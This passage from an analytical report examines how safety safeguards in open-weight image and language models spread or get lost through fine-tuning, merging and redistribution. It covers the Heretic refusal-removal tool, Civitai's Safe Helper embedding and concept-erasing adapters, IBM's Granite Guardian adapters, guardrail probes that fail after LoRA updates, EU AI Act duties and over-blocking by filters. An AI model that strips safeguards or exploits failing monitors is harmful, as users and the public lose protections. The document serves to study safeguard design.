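The evidence from 10a Labs supports this for some intermediaries but not others. The largest redistributor of safety-removed models takes requests from the public, in about 3,000 discussions so far, and 10a Labs puts the safety-removed share of its output at 80%. Another of the top three converts models in bulk, and copies safety-removed ones because it copies almost everything. 10a Labs puts their share of its output at 6%, but the report's own counts imply about 1.4% (364 copies out of more than 26,000 uploads), so both shares are best treated as rough.

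Even an intermediary who works from requests chooses between whole models. Nobody who asks for a 4-bit copy of a medical model specifies which of its behaviours to keep. Requests therefore affect which models get copied, but they don't filter out a safety LoRA that the maker has already merged into a model people want for other reasons.

Fine-tuners make more deliberate changes. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used information about 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to study what fine-tuners keep. They treated each model as the child of the one it came from and compared their listed traits. The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, and the task changed in 23% of cases.

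The changes tended to go in the same direction. Licences moved from restrictive to permissive terms, and models that listed many languages gave way to models that listed only a few, usually including English. Two children of the same parent resembled each other more, on average, than they resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because each child would drift from the parent in its own way. Laufer and colleagues infer that markets or developers' habits push derivatives towards similar changes.

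The licence results bear most directly on whether safeguards spread. Google's Gemma licence prohibits certain uses, including making pornography, and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass the agreement on. When a derivative had a different licence from its Gemma parent, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such restrictions. People who switched to these licences dropped limits on use that they had agreed to pass on.

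However, a fine-tuner can lose a licence label by leaving a field blank or accepting the default in an upload tool, while a model's tendency to refuse stays in its weights until something weakens it. Laufer and colleagues studied the information that people publish about models and did not test how the models behave. Their figures are evidence about what people bother to preserve, but can't be used to estimate how often refusals survive.

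Documentation is more directly relevant. A child model's page was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had pages labeled as automatically generated. A note such as "this model contains a safety LoRA, so test refusals again after merging" could easily disappear within a generation or two.

### An illustration of retention over several generations

Small losses at each step can add up. Suppose that every new derivative keeps its parent's safeguard with the same probability p, independently of what happened before, and that nobody ever restores a lost one. The share of lineages (chains of models, each made from the last) that still have the safeguard after n steps is

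pⁿ

The table uses made-up values of p, except for 0.85, which is about how often a derivative kept its parent's licence.

| Chance of keeping the safeguard at each step | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 44% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 67% |

If a safeguard has an 80% chance of surviving each step from one model to the next, only about a third of lineages still have it after five steps, compared with about 95% if the chance is 99%. A safeguard that seems fairly durable in a single fine-tuning test may therefore be rare among distant descendants.

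Most models are not distant descendants, though. Laufer and colleagues describe a family of 147 models based on IBM's Granite 3.1. It spans five generations, but only two of the eighteen models derived directly from the original have derivatives themselves. In many families, most derivatives are similarly close to the original, although a few chains run to nearly 40 generations. The first column of the table applies to derivatives made directly from the original.

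The calculation also treats the safeguard as either present or absent, but refusals weaken by degrees, and the probability of keeping them depends on the step. Averaging two models might halve a safety update, while some forms of compression barely affect refusals. The steps also aren't independent, since a maker who deliberately removes the safeguard from one model will probably remove it from the next.

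Allowing people to restore safeguards changes the long-run result. Suppose that p is 0.80 and that a derivative of an unprotected model gains a safeguard 10% of the time. After five steps, 45% of lineages have one instead of 33%. In the long run the share settles at a third instead of falling to zero, because gains and losses balance:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20) = 1/3

The argument's most important omission is that some models are copied more often than others. Suppose there is one protected model and one unprotected model, and every derivative keeps its parent's status. If each protected model has one child and each unprotected model has two, the fifth generation contains 1 protected model and 32 unprotected ones. Only 3% of that generation is protected, even though no lineage lost its safeguard. If the numbers of children were swapped, 97% would be protected. A protected model's other features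 could therefore matter more than how well its safeguard survives copying.

### Spreading less is different from never matching

The four premises support the prediction that when individuals choose their own modules, most will prefer an adapter that adds a skill or a style over a safeguard that offers them only refusals. The premises don't show that safeguards can never spread as widely as capabilities, because each describes a condition that someone could change.

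Setup can quickly become easier. Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of its internal workings. 10a Labs recounts that in November, a free tool called Heretic reduced the job to a single command. By the first quarter of 2026, Heretic accounted for 54% of new safety-removed models, and the number of people and groups making such models had grown from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. A tool that restores refusals could be just as simple, but it would probably have a smaller effect unless its users had a reason to want refusals, because Heretic gave people something they already wanted.

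Combining a safeguard with a useful improvement would give users a reason to adopt it. Han and Takahashi made a second version of their adapter, using ordinary instructions instead of harmless prompts to compute the safety direction. On a Qwen3-1.7B model fine-tuned on harmful data, it raised the safety score by 1.6 points, the score for answering harmless prompts by 4.5, and the score for knowledge and reasoning by 1.8. The original version had raised safety by 4.6 points but made the model refuse more harmless prompts. A user with no interest in safety might choose the second version because it makes the model more helpful. The result shows that a safety module can directly benefit its user, though it comes from one small model, and a second model in the same test improved much less.

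The comparison also depends on who is choosing. For a hobbyist who runs a model alone, all four premises are plausible, and a large gap between safety adapters and style adapters would be unsurprising. For a clinic or school that runs a public chatbot, premise 2 is often false, and a safety module may be more useful than another skill. If the argument is right, safety adapters should be much more common in public-facing services than on private computers. Nobody seems to have tested this. The argument also barely applies to people whose platform has already applied the safeguard for them.

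## Safeguards applied by platforms, tools and deployers

Many people generate text or images through a website where the company has already decided which adapters to load and which results to block. Those decisions depend on the company's incentives, and they apply to every user.

### Civitai's Safe Helper

Civitai is a model hub that also lets visitors generate images in the browser. In December 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that executives at OctoML, the company whose servers ran the generator, had said the generator was producing images that "could be categorized as child pornography". Civitai introduced a negative embedding called Civitai Safe Helper (Minor) on the day of that report, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

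Tusi, a Chinese model hub, hosts a copy of Civitai's description of a safety embedding under the title *审核用的-成年化..提示词👉*. The embedding steers the model away from drawing children, and the generator adds it when it detects a mature theme or keyword in a prompt. Civitai said it was meant as an additional safeguard against child sexual abuse material, including images that users might produce by accident from innocent prompts. Civitai expected most users not to notice it.

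Civitai already had an embedding called Safe Helper, which users could add if they wanted less explicit pictures. The new one was mandatory within the generator whenever a prompt triggered it. 404 Media found that Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images by the evening of 5 December. It may have been running for slightly longer than a day, because one user wrote on 5 December that they had seen it the night before, but an optional embedding could hardly have spread that fast.

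The 1.4 million figure measures only the embedding's reach. Civitai doesn't seem to have published a test of how often the embedding worked, and claimed only that it pushed the model away from depicting children as far as the technology allowed. Civitai also explained the change poorly. Users asked in reviews why the embedding was appearing on their images, and one thought it looked "a little shady" because the page named no author and gave little information.

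The embedding can also make it harder to recreate a picture from shared settings. *InjectableResource*, a Hugging Face copy of three embeddings that Civitai adds to prompts, carries a warning that they affect reproducibility. Image makers often publish a prompt with its seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, so that others can recreate the picture. Someone who uses the same settings at home without the hidden embedding has a different negative prompt and should get a different picture.

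This gives local users a reason to install a safety embedding even if they have no interest in safety, because they need it to match the website's results. Civitai published the file partly so that people could use it on their own computers or on other platforms, where it is optional.

### Civitai's move from adapters to filters

Civitai announced a more ambitious safeguard in April 2024, a "semi-permeable membrane" (SPM) that would remove the concept of children from existing image models. SPM is the name of the concept-erasing adapter that Lyu and colleagues designed, so this appears to be the clearest case of a published safety adapter in commercial use. Civitai trained several SPMs on different concepts and merged them into one, according to Portnoff (2024), in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, written for the child-protection organisation Thorn. (Thorn's reports rely on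 what companies tell it, and Thorn does not audit their answers.)

The SPMs protected only the models that Civitai ran on its own servers, so anyone who downloaded the same model got it without them. Civitai restricted certain models to its own generator, where it could apply both SPMs and filters. In Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025), Civitai said that it wanted to extend SPMs to every model it hosted, but had so far applied its approach to a single series of models and was testing it on the wider Stable Diffusion 1.5 family.

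Civitai's priorities seem to have changed in 2025. Its article *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) describes the safeguards it had in January: text patterns covering 18,000 concepts and permutations, a prompt-checking service from OpenAI, and SPMs. These mostly worked, but a developer had to write, review and release a fix for every new problem, which took days. In March, Civitai began scanning generated images with a vision model and adopted a tool that let its policy staff test a new rule on hundreds of images before applying it. Staff could then introduce a rule in hours.

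The article's list of safeguards in use that November includes text and image scans, detection of real people, and user ratings, but not SPMs. Civitai may still have been using SPMs, but they were no longer prominent.

A plausible technical reason for the change is that Civitai needs an SPM for each concept and may have to adjust it for each model, whereas a filter applied to finished images works regardless of which model generated them. A host with thousands of community models may therefore prefer filters even though it could load any adapter, so the weak incentives of individual users are not the only obstacle to safety adapters.

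### Why sites and services run filters

Companies that host content are accountable for it to partners, banks and regulators as well as to users. Civitai depended on OctoML for computing power, so OctoML's concern about abuse became a commercial problem for it. OctoML added its own filter to Civitai's generator within days of the 2023 investigation, then ended the business relationship.

Payment companies have had a similar influence. Civitai attributed its 2025 ban on models of real people partly to new rules in the United States and Europe, and 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* also reports pressure from payment processors. That April, Civitai had added several content categories to its filters to satisfy those processors. Six months later it launched a version of the site that took ordinary card payments through Stripe, and said its moderation system had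 made the deal possible.

A payment company can make the harm from a fake nude expensive for Civitai, even though the victim may never deal with Civitai. In Tsoy's model, this raises the accident cost that falls on the firm.

Small site owners have their own reasons to use safeguards. On a support forum for the website software Drupal, romulasry asked for help with an error from Falcons AI's image classifier, which they were using to stop people from uploading bad images. A more specialised filter, hfmlsoc's *ncii-guard-v02*, flags requests for non-consensual intimate images before they reach an image editor.

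Invoke sells its image-generation software as a hosted service and also gives away an open-source version, but it has less oversight when other people run the software. Both versions block models that Thorn lists as optimised to produce child abuse material. Invoke also monitors prompts in the hosted service, and had detected and reported 2,822 abusive ones by the time of *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025). It collects no usage data from the open-source version and told Thorn that it cannot fully control how people use that version.

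### A safeguard built by a maker of adult models

Platform rules can also lead individuals to create safeguards. One Hugging Face user had been making merged versions of the video generator LTX 2 for adult content. They felt a growing duty to prevent abuse of those merges, and cited a Civitai rule that asks contributors to make sure before uploading a model that it doesn't tend to produce photorealistic minors or certain kinds of disturbing imagery.

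The user built a tool that alters the text encoder. Its operator supplies one list of prompts to block and another to preserve. The tool finds the tokens that occur only in the first list, adds others with similar meanings, and corrupts their vectors so that the generator no longer receives a usable description of the concept. This resembles HiRM's approach, but it needs no training and runs on consumer hardware. The altered encoder should also work with any mix of models and LoRAs someone attaches to it. The user had first tried to generate blocking LoRAs automatically, but found that the process was slow and unreliable and ran short of memory.

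The demonstration blocks pizza, and the user never tested the tool on child abuse material because they didn't want to write such prompts, even for a good purpose. Meta told Thorn that United States law prohibits even attempts to create this material for testing, which limits how thoroughly Meta can check its own models. Civitai's rule therefore requires uploaders to show something they may be unable to test directly.

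When the user blocked "bicycle" with the tool, the generator still often drew one, because the rest of the prompt described a man riding something with pedals. Blocking more related tokens risks worsening the results of harmless prompts. The user acknowledged that people would probably switch to an unmodified encoder if one was easy to get, and suggested distributing the altered encoder inside an all-in-one model so that it came with something people wanted.

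This is one case, and the user retired from model-making soon afterwards. Hugging Face does not track downloads for the tool, so there is no evidence that anyone else adopted it. Still, the case contradicts the simplest version of the incentive argument, since a hobbyist in adult content spent time on a safeguard despite having little to gain personally.

### Three places for a default

A default safeguard is present unless the user removes it. A safety adapter could become one at three points between training and use.

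| | Fine-tuning library | Hub at upload | Inference host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The new fine-tune, and whichever reference models or safety LoRA the repair uses | The uploaded weights, the correct name of the original model, and computers for testing | The weights, and the prompts and outputs while the model runs |
| Who pays | The fine-tuner, in computing time and testing | The hub | The host, which can pass the cost on to customers |
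| What it misses | Other libraries, disabled defaults, and models already published | Earlier downloads, other hubs, and models nobody uploads | Models run locally or by another host |

A fine-tuning library would run the repair by default before anyone else received the model, while the fine-tuner still had the task data for testing. Many people would probably leave it on because they never changed the settings.

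No major fine-tuning library seems to apply such a repair by default. One reason for caution about doing so is that Safe LoRA gives uneven results at its default threshold. A useful default would have to include a short safety test, and fine-tuners would notice the time added by the test more than the repair itself.

A hub could test each model at upload and repair the ones that failed, or refuse to host them. Civitai considered running a fixed set of prompts through each new model on an isolated group of GPUs and scanning the results automatically. In 2024 it told Portnoff that it lacked the hardware for the number of models uploaded each day, but hoped to have a trial version later that year. In 2025 it again cited a lack of hardware and told Thorn that it expected a trial version later that year.

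A larger hub might be able to afford the testing. Hugging Face's model counts for January and August 2026 imply very roughly 2,400 new models a day. If each test took ten minutes on one GPU, a day's uploads would need 400 GPU-hours, or about 17 GPUs running continuously. Large language models would take much longer to test, but the hub could skip exact copies and start with popular models.

Without such tests, Civitai relied largely on automated checks of a model's description and sample images, and on reports from users. By the 2025 report it had removed 282 models after finding that they could produce child abuse or exploitation material. It restored only 15 of them, with safeguards added. Civitai also keeps digital fingerprints of removed files and blocks later uploads that match. An ordinary fingerprint changes whenever the file does, so a merged or compressed copy would normally get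 past this check.

**An inference host**, which runs models for other people, has the most control. It can load a safety LoRA, check prompts and outputs, and prevent customers from switching any of this off. But if customers can bring their own adapters, each adapter can still interfere with these safeguards.

Adding an adapter to a model can damage its probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested adding LoRA adapters to a model while leaving its probe unchanged. After the same amount of training, LoRAs trained on safety data damaged the probe more than one trained on Alpaca's general instructions. The paper's suggested interpretation is that safety training moved the activations for harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful.

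The damage was greatest after only 25 training steps, so a host cannot assume that a lightly trained adapter is harmless. One of the two safety datasets overlapped with the test questions, so that part of the comparison is less reliable. Still, a host that adds a safety LoRA to a model already monitored by a probe should reset the probe's alarm threshold, or it may block more harmless prompts than before.

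### Safety adapters from a vendor

IBM already publishes adapters for safety checks in its *Granite Guardian Library*, which contains four LoRAs for the small model Granite 4.0 Micro. One checks prompts or replies against a criterion such as violence or jailbreaking. Another checks whether a situation complies with a written policy, and can return "ambiguous". The other two detect and correct factual errors. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* says the libraries are available for all the Granite 4.1 models.

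These adapters act as filters without requiring a second full model, which saves memory, but they do not restore refusals. If a Granite model fine-tuned on customer records began answering dangerous questions, the Guardian adapter might flag such a question, but the application would still have to act on the result.

The application also has to trigger the check. IBM's earlier, experimental adapter for detecting jailbreaks with *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct* works only when the application inserts a special marker into the prompt. Without the marker, the model behaves as if the adapter weren't there.

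IBM has made installation easier with Granite Switch, a tool that combines a model and a set of adapters into one package. Developers choose which adapters to include, but the example command in IBM's instructions includes the Guardian library along with adapters for document search and general checks. A developer who copies the example gets the safety adapters too, much as DiffuseCraft's users get quality embeddings. Granite Switch can also move between adapters of a type IBM calls activated LoRAs without reprocessing the conversation, which reduces the computation needed for a safety check.

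The evidence does not yet show widespread adoption. One copy of the Guardian library's page showed 290 downloads in a month, and IBM Research describes Granite Switch as experimental. IBM's published accuracy gain, from 51% to 84% for a 3-billion-parameter model, is for an adapter that checks whether a reply follows instructions, not one that detects harm.

Training an adapter to judge safety can also cause failures that don't show up in a headline score. *guard-lora-t1c-mlp*, a failed experiment that its maker published on Hugging Face, is one of three LoRAs for a safety filter. All three helped the filter catch more harmful content, but they stopped it from returning one of its possible verdicts, because the training data treated safety as a yes-or-no question. One also nearly doubled the false alarm rate. A service that relied on the missing verdict, perhaps to send borderline cases to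 a person, would lose that option without any error message.

### Duties on people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, but seldom on people who fine-tune them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the Commission's fallback thresholds as a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those that pose systemic risk.

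Ordinary LoRA training is nowhere near even the lower figure. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter for each token of text. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would then take

6 × 8,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², or roughly 70,000 times as much.

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that few modifications are likely to qualify at present, though the Commission expects more to in future. Anyone whose modification qualifies must meet duties such as providing documentation and a summary of the training data, but only for the modification itself. Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model on that scale must meet all the duties for such models.

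CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company selling a product built on a lightly fine-tuned model counts as the provider of an AI system, with any duties that follow from that, but takes on no extra duties as a model provider. The law may therefore give the company a reason to check its chatbot, while the person who uploaded the fine-tune usually has no duty as a model provider to repair it. Civitai's testing rule requires more of that uploader than these provisions do, although Civitai doesn't test each upload to enforce it.

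### Objections to safeguards that users don't choose

Wrongful refusals are the most immediate drawback. When OctoML added its filter, a Civitai community manager warned users that it was very conservative and would probably block safe images. Invoke told Portnoff that its filter errs towards false alarms and that it had not found an abusive prompt getting through unreported. This is weak reassurance, because the prompts a filter misses are the hardest for the company to find.

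False alarms are hard to avoid when abuse is rare. Civitai reported that its prompt checks found violations in 0.027% of requests, and that its image detectors were 75% to 80% accurate. Suppose 270 out of a million images are abusive, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 20% of harmless images. It would flag 216 abusive images and nearly 200,000 harmless ones. Civitai's system presumably does much better by combining several detectors, and people review the images it flags. But a host that automatically blocked every flagged image would mostly block legitimate work.

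This problem is harder to notice with Safe Helper, which changes the picture instead of refusing the request. Someone making lawful images of adults may get a different result and not know why. A notice on each affected image would at least let that person complain.

Central control is a concern even when a filter works perfectly, because someone has to decide what it blocks. The bans described in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* also covered depictions of self-harm. An artist might have a serious reason to depict self-harm, and a payment company is not obviously qualified to judge that reason. Civitai can use the same system to correct a mistaken rule or impose a new restriction within hours. Open weights limit this power, since an artist with a suitable computer can leave the website and keep the model.

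That same freedom leads to migration. Civitai looked for a more permissive host when OctoML began to block explicit images. It said it wanted a provider who believed in "the open source way", and it had announced a potential replacement by that Saturday morning. Estimates of how many people had a reason to move differ widely. One user claimed that 90% of the site's content was not safe for work, while Civitai's chief executive had argued that less than 20% was even "PG-13 or above".

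There is little evidence about individual users. One Civitai creator recorded a 20% fall in daily image generations with their models in the weeks after the April 2025 rules, and blamed the new moderation. But the creator measured the fall from a peak, and popular models often lose users anyway. The figures also don't show whether users moved to another service or stopped generating images.

Migration weakens a mandatory safeguard most against people who intend harm, because they have the strongest reason to switch hosts. It matters less for accidental harm, because people who don't want explicit pictures from innocent prompts have no reason to leave a service that prevents them. Running a model at home also takes time and a good graphics card. A host can further limit migration by not letting people download a model, as Civitai did with some of its models, but then the model is no longer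 open in the way that made sharing adapters possible.
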